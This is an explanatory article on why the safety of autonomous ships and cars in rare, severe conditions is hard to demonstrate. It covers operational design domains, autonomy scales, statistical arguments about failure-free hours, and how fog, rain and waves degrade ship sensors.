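# Autonomous ships and vehicles in rare and severe conditions: why safety is hard to show and what trials reveal

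## Rare conditions, operating limits and how a self-navigating ship works

A maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS, is a ship that can operate to some degree without human action. The term comes from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. It covers both a crewed freighter whose software can steer around other traffic and a ship that crosses an ocean with no one aboard. Driverless cars raise many of the same safety problems, and shipping has borrowed much of its vocabulary for autonomy from them.

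One such ship is the Hokuren Maru No. 2, a 173.8-metre cargo vessel that trucks and trailers drive onto and off. It sails between Kushiro, in Hokkaido, and Hitachi, up the coast from Tokyo, a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres. It is one of four Japanese ships with certificates for autonomous navigation in commercial service. The Nippon Foundation (2026), which finances the programme behind all four, says the route has heavy fishing traffic and thick fog.

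On a clear morning in a light wind, the ship's radar picks up merchant vessels at long range, and those vessels also broadcast their positions by radio. The horizon is sharp in the camera images. If a tanker is going to cross ahead, the software has plenty of time and open water, and any of several small turns would avoid a collision. These are nominal conditions, the ordinary ones for which the designers mainly built and tested the system.

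The same ship may also meet fog on the same stretch of coast, with a swell from the side (a beam sea) that makes it roll. The cameras show only grey. Ahead, a dozen fishing boats stop and turn without warning as they follow fish, and some of the small ones don't transmit their position by radio. None of these conditions is exotic, and fog alone may not even be rare on this route. But the ship meets all three together much less often than any one of them, and a mistake then has worse consequences. The rare and adverse end of the range of conditions is called the tail, a term from statistics for the thin far end of a distribution.

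### Three kinds of rare condition

Among rare conditions, storms are easy to think about because they are a known hazard and forecasters usually see them coming. A designer can quantify the wind and waves and either build the ship to withstand them or require it to stay in port.

Unfamiliar combinations of familiar conditions are harder. The fog scene above is one example, and it gets worse if another ordinary problem is added, such as a radar failure halfway through. Engineers may have tested the system in fog, in a swell and among fishing boats on separate days, but never in all three at once.

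Some cases go unlisted because the system's designers don't know about them. In pair trawling, for example, two boats drag a single net between them, but on radar they look like two boats with a gap. If the designers had never heard of pair trawling, their software might treat the gap as open water. Fishermen wouldn't consider this situation rare, so an unlisted case isn't necessarily an uncommon one, and the designers have no way of counting the cases they left out.

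### From sensor to rudder

A self-navigating ship has to look around, work out what is going on, choose a course and steer it, as an officer on watch does. Engineers usually group these tasks under guidance, navigation and control, as the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) does. The tasks are easier to follow as a sequence in which each step takes its input from the one before.

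A self-navigating ship uses several sensors to track its surroundings and its own movement. Radar gives the distance and bearing of faraway objects, and cameras add visual detail. Lidar, which times reflected laser pulses, maps the immediate surroundings in three dimensions. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors track the ship's own position and motion. The automatic identification system (AIS) is a radio broadcast of a ship's identity and position. Unlike the other sources, it depends on the other vessel, so it misses boats that do not transmit. *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) reviews the same sensors and concludes that together they can give an autonomous ship better awareness than a crewed one. That may well be right on a clear day, but whether it holds in fog needs to be measured.

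Not every ship carries the full set of sensors, and people still fill some of the gaps. MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison of the four Japanese ships on the transport ministry's website that predates their certification, lists radar and AIS as inputs to the system on all four. The Hokuren Maru No. 2 and the new container ship Genbu had cameras with a 360-degree view, while people kept the visual lookout on the ferry Olympia Dream Seto. On all four ships, people also identified other vessels' lights and signal shapes, including those that would identify a pair of trawlers, and listened for sound signals and radio calls.

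Next, software merges the sensor data into one traffic picture. The difficult step is association, which means working out that a radar echo, a shape on camera and an AIS message all come from the same boat. *NavEYE* (2026), a system for doing this with cameras, AIS and radar, treats association as one of the key technologies for perceiving other ships. The software can mistakenly merge two boats into one, so that a boat disappears from the picture, or split one boat into two, so that the ship may swerve to avoid something that is not there. All later steps rely on this picture as their only information about the sea.

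The planner is the software that chooses course and speed from the picture. For each nearby vessel it needs two numbers: how close the two ships will come if neither changes anything (the closest point of approach, CPA), and how long until that happens (TCPA). If **r** is the other vessel's position relative to the ship and **v** its relative velocity, then

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|.

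Suppose another ship is 6 nautical miles ahead and 1 mile off to the side, on an opposite and parallel course, and the two close at 30 knots. They will pass 1 mile apart in 12 minutes. This assumes that **v** stays constant, which is a fair assumption for a tanker but a poor one for a boat hauling nets.

An autonomous ship's planner must avoid other ships while obeying the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two powered ships in sight of each other are crossing, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side gives way, and the other holds its course and speed. In fog, when neither can see the other, neither has right of way, and both must slow to a safe speed and take early action to keep clear. A change in visibility therefore affects which manoeuvre is correct as well as the quality of the data.

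The controller turns the chosen route into orders for the engines and rudder. Wind and waves keep pushing the ship off course, so the controller repeatedly compares the actual heading and position with the planned ones and corrects the difference. According to the Nippon Foundation, the system on the Hokuren Maru No. 2, as first developed, had five subsystems that together displayed hazards that AIS and radar miss, proposed a route around them and steered the ship along it.

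The people who work alongside this chain may be on the bridge, elsewhere on board, or in a remote operations centre, a control room on land from which staff monitor ships and can take over. The DFFAS Consortium, a group of Japanese companies developing one of these systems, aims for a ship that can sail safely with nobody on the bridge but a crew still aboard, because it expects to return to an ordinary watch in an emergency. Kondo's (近藤) study of the skills that remote operators need, *自動運航船の遠隔操船者の能力要件に関する検討*, describes several possible divisions of labour. In one, the software watches and steers while two officers do the listening and talk to other ships. In another, the software does everything, and two officers hurry to the bridge when conditions exceed its limits.

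### The operational design domain

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the stated range of weather, place, traffic and vehicle state within which the system may run itself. MLIT's *自動運航船の安全基準・検査方法* (2025), the Japanese safety standard, defines it as the range of operation in which the system is designed to work properly, and has a separate term for the range in which the whole ship can sail safely. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a voluntary code from May 2026, makes the same distinction. For example, fog can make a camera useless, putting it outside its own domain, while the ship as a whole continues safely by other means.

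A worked example helps. In 2021 Ugé and Hochgeschurz, in *Learning to Swim*, set out a preliminary ODD for B ZERO, a project to let a crewed ship leave its bridge empty for eight hours at a time. It has fifteen factors. When one of them reaches its limit, the system calls an officer, who must either take over at once or come and assess the situation. After assessing it, the officer may leave the software in charge. These are some of the entries:

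| Factor | Limit | Officer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Wind | Beaufort force 8 (a gale) or more | Take over |
| Visibility | 3 nautical miles or less | Assess |
| Roll angle | 10° or more | Assess |
| Pitch angle | 25° or more | Assess |
| Vessel to which the ship must give way | CPA of 1.5 nautical miles or less, TCPA of 12 minutes or less | Assess |
| Lost radar contact | Within 12 nautical miles, with no AIS data | Assess |
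| Traffic density | "Heavy", not yet defined | Take over |
| Equipment | Failure of any one of twelve systems, such as radar, GPS or steering gear | Take over |

The numbers are less certain than they look, because they came from a questionnaire and two workshops with the project's partners, only six of whom answered the questionnaire. Ugé and Hochgeschurz concede that the limits are based more on human capabilities than on the system's own, and that it was not yet clear how a ship would measure visibility. They also want the captain to be able to adjust many of the thresholds. This is understandable in a first draft, but how informative it is to say that a ship is "within its ODD" depends on how well the limits were worked out.

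The fifteen factors include the ship's roll and pitch, which reflect rough water, but not wave height itself. Elsewhere, the same paper gives the B ZERO project's safe limit as waves of up to 6 metres. Mariners grade waves by sea state, a numbered scale that runs from 0 for a glassy calm to 9 for waves above 14 metres. The scale uses significant wave height, which is roughly the average height of the highest third of the waves. Sea state 4 ("moderate") means 1.25 to 2.5 metres and sea state 6 means 4 to 6 metres, so the B ZERO limit is at the top of sea state 6. Ugé and Hochgeschurz list wave direction as a separate parameter because the scale leaves it out, and a ship that rides comfortably head-on into waves may roll badly when the same waves come from the side.

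A bigger weakness is that the table sets each limit separately. A ship in a force 7 wind, with visibility of 3.5 miles and a roll of 9 degrees, is within all three limits, so the system does not call anyone. But the table has no rows for combinations, so it cannot show whether the ship is safe in all three conditions at once. Adding those rows would be impractical. If each of the fifteen factors had just three settings (good, marginal and bad), there would be 3¹⁵ combinations, or more than 14 million. Many of those could never occur, since wind raises waves and the two tend to get worse together. For the same reason, multiplying the separate odds of bad settings would understate how often they occur together.

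### Degrees of autonomy and "Level 4"

The IMO has long sorted autonomous ships into four degrees, which Morgan (2026) describes in *IMO Adopts MASS Code*. At Degree One, the crew is aboard and software supports its decisions. At Degree Two, someone elsewhere operates the ship, with seafarers still on board. At Degree Three, the ship is controlled remotely with no crew aboard, and at Degree Four, the ship's own systems determine what it does. The scale covers where the people are and who is in control, but not the weather. Ugé and Hochgeschurz raise roughly this objection, saying that the scale leaves out the surroundings and traffic the ship can cope with.

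Japan's four ships use another scale. Their backers call them "Level 4 equivalent", after the levels of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International drew up for cars. Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Automated Passenger Ferry (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2025) defines Level 4 in a footnote as fully automated operation without human intervention, in a designated area and under certain conditions. It adds that the project borrowed the car definition for convenience while the IMO was still discussing one for ships. A Level 5 vessel could pilot itself anywhere, in all conditions. According to the DFFAS Consortium, Level 5 frees the driver's hands, eyes and mind from driving, whereas at Level 4 the mind is free only sometimes, depending on the ODD.

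Degree Four on the IMO's scale is easily confused with Level 4 on the car scale. Degree Four means a ship that runs itself with no crew aboard and no one steering from shore. Level 4 means a system that runs itself within its ODD, and a ship with such a system can still have a full crew. A ferry that navigated by itself only on calm days and a freighter that did so in anything short of a gale could both be Level 4, so the ODD is needed to know what weather a Level 4 system can handle.

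A wind limit in the ODD addresses only storms, and it works only if the system detects in time that it has reached the limit. Unusual combinations of conditions can fall within every limit, and cases the ODD does not list have no limit. The MASS Code defines validation as testing that covers "normal, abnormal and adverse operating conditions". The Hokuren Maru No. 2 can gather evidence about normal conditions on almost any voyage. Evidence about abnormal and adverse conditions accumulates slowly, and nobody wants to get it from accidents. What would justify believing that the system is safe in conditions it has rarely encountered?

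## Why trouble-free hours prove little about rare conditions

The most obvious evidence that a ship's software is safe is that it has steered for thousands of hours without a failure. Statistics can be used to work out how strong that evidence is.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at a constant average rate of λ times per hour, and failures are independent of one another. If λ is small, the chance of getting through one hour without a failure is about 1 − λ, so the chance of getting through N hours is about (1 − λ)ᴺ, which is very close to e^(−λN).

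A clean record never rules out a high failure rate completely, because a bad system can be lucky. But the higher the rate, the luckier the system must have been. By convention, statisticians reject any rate so high that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The highest rate that survives is the one where e^(−λN) = 0.05, so

λ = −ln(0.05) / N = 2.996 / N ≈ 3 / N.

By the rule of three, if a system runs for 10,000 hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/10,000, or 0.0003 per hour. That is one failure in about 3,300 hours. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the record can't establish that. Halving the bound takes twice as many failure-free hours.

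### Splitting the rate by condition

The overall rate is an average over all the conditions the ship met. If wᵢ is the share of time the ship spends in condition i, and λᵢ is the failure rate in that condition, then

λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₙλₙ.

Suppose a hypothetical ship sails for 10,000 hours without a failure, a little more than a year of continuous sailing, and spends 2% of that time in heavy weather. That gives 9,800 calm hours and 200 rough ones. Applied to each separately, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 0.0003 per hour in calm weather (3/9,800) and 0.015 per hour in heavy weather (3/200). The heavy-weather bound is about fifty times higher, although the ship never failed in either condition.

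A rate of 0.015 per hour is one failure in 67 hours. A ship that sails all year in the same mix of weather spends about 175 hours in rough conditions, so this failure-free record can't rule out two or three failures a year, all in rough weather. The overall figure doesn't reveal this, because a ship that failed only in rough weather, at 0.015 per hour, would average 2% of that rate across all hours, or 0.0003, which is still within the overall bound.

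More sailing lowers the heavy-weather bound, but slowly. Matching the calm-weather bound would take 9,800 trouble-free hours in heavy weather. Heavy weather makes up 2% of the time at sea, so one ship would need 490,000 hours, or 56 years of continuous sailing. A fleet of 56 ships could do it in one year if they all ran the same software and nobody changed it.

### Ultra-high reliability and the long wait

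Engineers faced this problem with aircraft long before ships. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a flight system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would take, on average, more than a million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

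The two NASA researchers then asked whether less testing would be enough if engineers fixed each bug they found. They fitted a curve to data from a program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to under 0.001 after the sixth, then extended the curve. On that projection, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

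Redundancy looks more promising, but its calculated benefit assumes that components fail independently, and Butler and Finelli show that testing can't confirm this at very low error rates. If three separately written programs vote on every output, the system fails only when at least two are wrong together. If each program has a one-in-a-million chance of error and the errors are independent, the chance of a system failure is about three in a trillion. But suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. Joint failures would then be about a thousand times more frequent than independence predicts, yet a century of testing would probably never reveal this. In an earlier experiment, the computer scientists Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than independent errors would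 produce. A ship that relies on radar to back up its cameras also depends on the assumption that the two fail independently.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should expect after watching it run without failure for t₀ hours. In their model, the chance that it survives another t hours is

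t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 10,000 trouble-free hours the chance of another 10,000 is 50%. The hypothetical ship has had 200 trouble-free hours in heavy weather, so it has the same chance of getting through the next 200, which would take about fourteen months to accumulate. Over a working life of twenty years it would meet about 3,500 hours of heavy weather, and its chance of getting through all of them without trouble is about 5%.

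Assuming complete ignorance is harsh, since the people who build ships know something about them. Littlewood and Strigini accept this, and their formula allows for prior knowledge. But they calculate that an assessor who tests a program for a thousand hours, and wants to conclude that it will probably run for a million without failing, essentially has to believe that before the test starts.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the functional safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but another part of the standard notes that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

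An autonomous cargo ship may need far less reliability than an aircraft, so the million-year figures don't apply to it. But the ratio of hours available to hours needed can be just as bad, even for a modest reliability target, if the relevant hours come only in storms.

### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked through the same problem for cars at the research organisation RAND. If R is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, then n clean miles give confidence C = 1 − Rⁿ, and so

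n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars have a death rate no higher than this, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. This figure comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. *Driving to Safety* covers three questions about how much test driving is needed, and this calculation answers only the easiest.

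| Goal, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show, with no failures, that the rate is no higher than this | 275 million miles (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Show that cars are 20% safer than human drivers | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

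The third goal also limits the risk that a safer car fails by chance, since a car that really is 20% safer should have at least an 80% chance of passing the test. The closer a car's safety is to a human driver's, the longer the test must be. Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Not everyone accepts that billions of miles are necessary. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020), a safety consultant's analysis of real crash data, put the requirement "only in the millions" for fleets in California, the United States as a whole and China, but at 1.9 billion for Sweden, where fatal crashes are already very rare. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask, since 275 million is also "in the millions".

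For rare conditions, the more important limitation is that Kalra and Paddock calculated their figures for vehicles that can drive anywhere a human can, and compared them with human averages over all weather. If 2% of the 275 million miles were in heavy rain, the fleet would have driven 5.5 million miles in it. By the rule of three, no deaths over that distance would put an upper limit of about 55 per 100 million miles on the death rate in heavy rain, which is fifty times the human average. A fleet could therefore pass the test while providing very little evidence about its safety in heavy rain.

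### Where the assumptions fail

All these figures assume that the system doesn't change, that hours are independent of each other, and that test conditions match those in service. Real programmes break all three assumptions, mostly in ways that make a trouble-free record weaker evidence of safety than it appears.

A software update can introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make a program, and that the only apparent way to regain confidence is to run the new version for a long time. Suppose the invented ship gets a new version every three months. Each version then sails for about 2,190 hours, 44 of them in heavy weather. If only the current version's hours count, the upper bound on its failure rate in heavy weather never falls below about 0.07 per hour, or one failure in 15 hours.

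Discarding all the old evidence is surely too strict when an update only changes the colour of a warning light. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, give a reason why old evidence may remain partly relevant after bigger changes too. If a simple, separate safety system can stop the vehicle and is left unchanged, the accident rate may stay roughly constant while the learned software around it changes. They call this a first approximation, because new software fails in new ways and so makes new demands on the safety system.

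The hours aren't independent either. The 200 heavy-weather hours might come from eight storms of 25 hours each. Within a storm, the ship meets much the same waves from much the same direction, so each additional hour adds little evidence. In the extreme case, each storm counts as a single trial. The rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials, and the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of failure per storm is 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or 31%. The effective number of trials is somewhere between eight and 200, but we can't tell where from the log.

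The same difficulty arises in software tests. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe independence between successive decisions of a car's safety monitor as "only approximate, at best". *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relaxes this assumption by letting a failure make another failure on the next run more or less likely. The assessor states in advance how confident they are in each kind of dependence. This is more realistic than assuming independence, but it adds another number that must be justified.

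The choice of route and day can also limit how much rough weather the software faces. Trial managers sensibly wait for good weather, and captains sensibly take over when the sea gets rough. The hours a captain spends in control count as the captain's exposure, not the software's. If the captain takes over in all heavy weather, the software has zero hours of exposure to it, so dividing 3 by those hours gives no upper bound on its failure rate in heavy weather.

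Even hours that do count may mix conditions in different proportions from those the ship will meet later. If the invented ship moves, unchanged, to a winter route with heavy weather 10% of the time, its existing evidence shows only that its overall failure rate could be as high as 0.0018 per hour, six times the bound from the summer record. Littlewood and Strigini write that reliability is a property of a product in a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

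When a human overrides the system, known as an intervention, the record also doesn't show whether the ship would have hit something otherwise. Kalra and Paddock note that car developers reconstruct such cases afterwards to estimate what the vehicle would have done. Salako and Muhammad caution that a reconstruction depends on the model behind it. They also show that when a log records failures without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. Similarly, if a log omits the weather, nobody can split its hours by condition.

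### Many rare events together

So far, "heavy weather" has stood for a single condition that a designer can name and count. Unlisted cases and odd combinations are harder because there may be very many of them. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has made the heavy-tail argument that many different rare events can together make up most of the risk.

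Two hypothetical ships show why the number of kinds of dangerous event matters. Both ships meet a dangerous event once in 100 hours on average. The first faces ten kinds, each occurring about once in 1,000 hours, and the second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring about once in 10 million hours. After 10,000 hours, each ship has met about 100 events. The first ship's engineers have seen every kind about ten times, and fixing all ten removes the danger. The second ship's engineers have seen about 100 kinds, nearly all of them just once, and fixing all of those removes only 0.1% of the danger.

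The early accident rate does not distinguish the two ships. Whether real traffic resembles the first or the second is an empirical question, and probably the most important one about rare conditions. Software gives some reason to expect the second pattern. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A thousand such faults would together produce an error about every five years.

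The logs do contain a clue, which is how many kinds of event have turned up exactly once. I. J. Good published a method for using it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If an observer has recorded N events, and n₁ kinds have appeared exactly once, then the Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N.

To see why, we can remove each event from the log in turn and ask whether it would be new to someone who had seen only the rest. It would be new if it was the only one of its kind, so the share of events that would be new is n₁/N.

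Suppose the ship with 10,000 trouble-free hours also recorded 200 surprises, situations that its designers hadn't listed but that it handled safely. It met 180 of them in 9,800 hours of calm weather, including 45 of kinds seen only once. It met the other 20 in 200 hours of heavy weather, including 15 of kinds seen only once. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is then 45/180, or 25%, in calm weather and 15/20, or 75%, in heavy weather. Surprises are also more frequent in heavy weather, so the ship should meet a new kind about every 13 hours there, compared with about every 220 hours in calm weather.

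This is one of the few methods that give any estimate of what designers have missed, and it needs only a well-kept log. But the result depends on how someone sorts events into kinds. Giving every type of fishing gear its own entry produces many more one-offs than treating "fishing boat turns suddenly" as a single kind. Someone also has to notice the surprise, and if the software mistakes a pair of trawlers for two unconnected boats, the event might never be logged. Finally, the method estimates only how often new things happen, not how dangerous they are or whether the ship will cope with the next one as it did with the last.

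### Adding what the engineers already know

The rule of three uses only the clean record, but engineers usually know more. They may have inspected the design, tested its parts, and built in a simple backup. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine such knowledge with the record by starting from a prior (what the assessor believed before the test) and updating it with the results.

The Bayesian method also changes what "95%" means. In the rule of three, it means that a system failing more often than the claimed limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. In the Bayesian method, it is the probability the assessor gives to the failure rate being below that limit. But a full prior requires a probability for every possible failure rate, and no one has grounds for that much detail. When the record contains no failures, the invented details can determine the result.

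Zhao and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only one main belief, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than ε", where ε is the engineers' target. Countless priors fit that belief. The method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test and reports that confidence. If the test produces no failures, the worst prior puts 90% of the probability at ε, the highest rate the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above p, the rate the assessor hopes to rule out, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one.

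Write θ for the prior confidence and c for the confidence wanted at the end. With no failures, their theorem then reduces to approximately

n ≈ ln[ c(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − c)) ] / (p − ε).

For cars, p is the human death rate and the target, ε, is a hundred times lower. An assessor with 90% prior confidence that the car meets the target needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. The classical method needs 275 million, and an assessor with only 10% prior confidence needs 476 million. No number of miles without a death can support a claim of a rate below ε, because the assessor stated no prior confidence in a lower rate. Deaths greatly increase the mileage needed. With 43 deaths on record, a claim that needs about 5 billion miles by the classical method needs 79 billion by this one, even with 90% prior confidence.

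The formula also applies to storms. Suppose engineers want to show that there is less than one failure per 1,000 hours of heavy weather, and their target is one per 10,000 hours.

| Prior confidence in the target | Clean heavy-weather hours needed for 95% |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| Rule of three, no prior | 3,000 |

With 90% prior confidence, the saving is large. But the invented ship has only 200 hours, and solving the same formula for c shows that those hours raise an assessor's confidence from 90% to just 91.5%. The assessor had nearly all of that confidence before the ship met a storm. This is reasonable if the 90% was based on strong evidence, such as a verified backup that works in high seas, but the calculation is circular if it was based on a good record in calm weather. Zhao and colleagues concede that justifying a prior strong enough for the safety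 levels people want from autonomous cars "remains an unsolved problem".

More recent work tries to apply evidence from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) examines how much a car's safe winter driving shows about its safety in summer. The assessor adds a second belief, that summer is no more dangerous than winter. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% confident of this because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand trouble-free winter scenarios then count as much as about 120 trouble-free summer ones. Past a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the assessor's stated beliefs limit how much the winter evidence can show.

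Even this exchange rate of roughly eight to one applies only when developers are confident that the new conditions are no more dangerous than those already tested. A ship's developers have plenty of calm hours but need to know about storms, and no mariner would accept that storms are no more dangerous than calm weather.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than collisions, so a record without failures may still contain many near misses. Hydrologists use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, to estimate a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels. The same method would estimate the chance of a ship collision from the pattern of near misses.

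The measure might be the closest point of approach (CPA) that each pair of ships actually reached. The analyst picks a threshold u, say half a nautical mile, and looks only at passes closer than that. Under fairly broad conditions, the amounts by which ships cross a sufficiently extreme threshold follow a curve called the generalised Pareto distribution, with a scale σ and a shape ξ. If a collision is a passing distance of zero (ignoring the size of the ships), then

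chance of collision per encounter = (share of passes closer than u) × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

When ξ is zero, the last term becomes e^(−u/σ). When ξ is negative, the curve ends at a finite distance, and when it is positive, the probability of more extreme cases falls slowly.

In principle, a hundred close passes carry far more information than zero collisions, and an analyst could fit the curve to heavy-weather encounters alone. But the estimate depends heavily on ξ. Suppose a ship has 2,000 encounters, 100 of them closer than half a mile, and the fitted scale is 0.08 miles.

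| Shape ξ | Estimated chance of a collision per encounter |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | Zero |
| −0.1 | 1 in 360,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 2,600 |

With 100 close passes, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. That is too large for us to use the data to distinguish a ship that would collide once in 360,000 encounters from one that would collide once in 2,600. If ξ is two standard errors below zero, the curve gives a collision zero probability. In heavy weather there might be only five close passes, and the range would be wider still.

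More data would narrow that range, but it wouldn't help justify the assumption that a collision is a slightly more extreme near miss. The assumption is reasonable for some failures. If waves push a ship off course by varying amounts, the large errors probably follow the same pattern as the small ones. Software failures are often different. Littlewood and Strigini observe that particular, non-obvious combinations of events trigger them, rather than too much of some measurable stress. If the software treats two fishing boats as one, the planner can keep a comfortable distance from the boat it has registered and steer straight at the other, even if there were no close passes beforehand.

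## How fog, rain and waves degrade sensing

A ship that has met dense fog only a few times provides little data for statistical analysis, but physicists can calculate how fog affects light and how rain affects radar echoes. They can use these calculations to predict which sensors will fail in which conditions, and at roughly what distance.

### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter some of the light from a boat away from the camera. They also scatter daylight towards it, which covers the scene in a grey veil called airlight. As a result, the contrast between the boat and the horizon shrinks with distance. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, the World Meteorological Organization's guide for weather observers, gives the law that Koschmieder established in 1924:

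C = C₀ e^(−σx),

where C₀ is the contrast at close range, x is the distance and σ is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the fog weakens light per metre.

The guide assumes that an observer can just recognise a black object when its contrast has fallen to 5%. This happens at a distance of about 3/σ, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. Meteorologists use this distance as their measure of visibility.

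Fog means visibility below 1 kilometre. When visibility is exactly 1 kilometre, σ is 0.003 per metre, and a black hull keeps 22% of its contrast at 500 metres, 5% at 1,000 metres and 0.25% at 2,000 metres. Most boats aren't black, and the contrast of a grey fishing boat that starts at 30% at close range drops to 5% at ln(0.30/0.05)/0.003, or about 600 metres. If the boat and the ship are closing at 20 knots, they would then meet in 58 seconds. Under the B ZERO limits, an officer would be called up to 12 minutes before the closest approach.

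A more sensitive camera doesn't help much, because contrast falls exponentially with distance. If the camera could detect the boat at 2.5% contrast instead of 5%, its range would grow by ln(2)/0.003, or about 230 metres. Doubling the sensitivity again would add only another 230 metres.

At night the camera detects lights. Their brightness falls with the square of the distance, and fog dims them further. A light just visible at 3 nautical miles in perfectly clear air would be visible only out to about 1,100 metres in the same fog.

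Darkness, glare and water on the lens can obscure a camera's view even without fog. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026), a small unmanned vessel used a camera to find and collect floating bottles. Most of the bottles it missed were far away, low in contrast or lost in sun glare. Thermal cameras work in the dark but are limited by heavy rain and hot backgrounds, according to Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) in *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) reports that ripples and wakes also cause both false and missed detections.

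### Lidar

Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that gets through is e^(−2σx), where σ is the fog's extinction coefficient and x is the distance to the object. If fog weakens the laser's near-infrared light about as much as visible light, then for a boat 150 metres away, 41% of the signal gets through when visibility is 1 kilometre, but only 1% when visibility is 200 metres.

Fog droplets also reflect light straight back to the sensor (backscatter). A conventional lidar picks out peaks in the returning light and treats them as objects, but in dense fog, droplets close to the sensor can produce a larger peak than a boat behind them. *Fog-FWL* (2026) found that conventional peak detection discards most of the returns from real objects in these conditions. Its method records the whole returning waveform and searches it for the small bump that an object leaves. The dataset doesn't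 yet include natural fog.

Lidar's short range limits its use at sea even in good weather. Its useful range is usually 100 to 200 metres, according to *NavEYE*, while other ships are often several miles away. That makes it more useful for docking than for avoiding traffic. Lidar is also unreliable for measuring waves. In tests reported in *Real-Time Stereo-Based Ocean Surface Mapping for Robotic Floating Platforms*, a 128-beam lidar with a 240-metre range failed to detect the surface of deep water at all.

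### Radar and sea clutter

Marine radar uses waves about 3 centimetres long in the X-band and 10 centimetres long in the S-band, and fog droplets barely affect waves of that length. IMO radar standards call for X-band to distinguish objects that are close together and S-band to keep detecting objects in fog, rain and rough water. Liu and colleagues write that X-band radar "will fail in poor visibility conditions", which seems too strong for fog, though heavy rain does weaken its echoes. The drawback of S-band is that a typical navigation buoy reflects only about a tenth as much as it does in the X-band.

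Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Simulation Framework for Verification and Validation of Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, model these losses for a ship simulator, because many existing simulators emphasise nominal conditions. In their model the strength of an echo relative to the receiver's noise is proportional to

A / (R⁴ L),

where A is the object's echoing area, R is its distance and L is the loss in rain and fog. The fourth power makes range fairly resistant to weather, since rain has to remove fifteen-sixteenths of the echo to halve the detection range.

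Measurements become less accurate before the echo is too weak to detect. Errors in distance and speed are inversely proportional to the square root of the signal-to-noise ratio, so losing three-quarters of the echo's power doubles them. The planner extrapolates from these measurements, so an error in speed causes a position error that grows with time. If the estimate of another vessel's sideways speed is off by 1 knot, its predicted position 12 minutes ahead will be off by 0.2 nautical miles.

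Waves are a more serious problem than rain because they reflect radar too. Their echoes, known as sea clutter, can hide a small boat or look like one. A more powerful transmitter doesn't help, because it strengthens the waves' echoes as much as the boat's.

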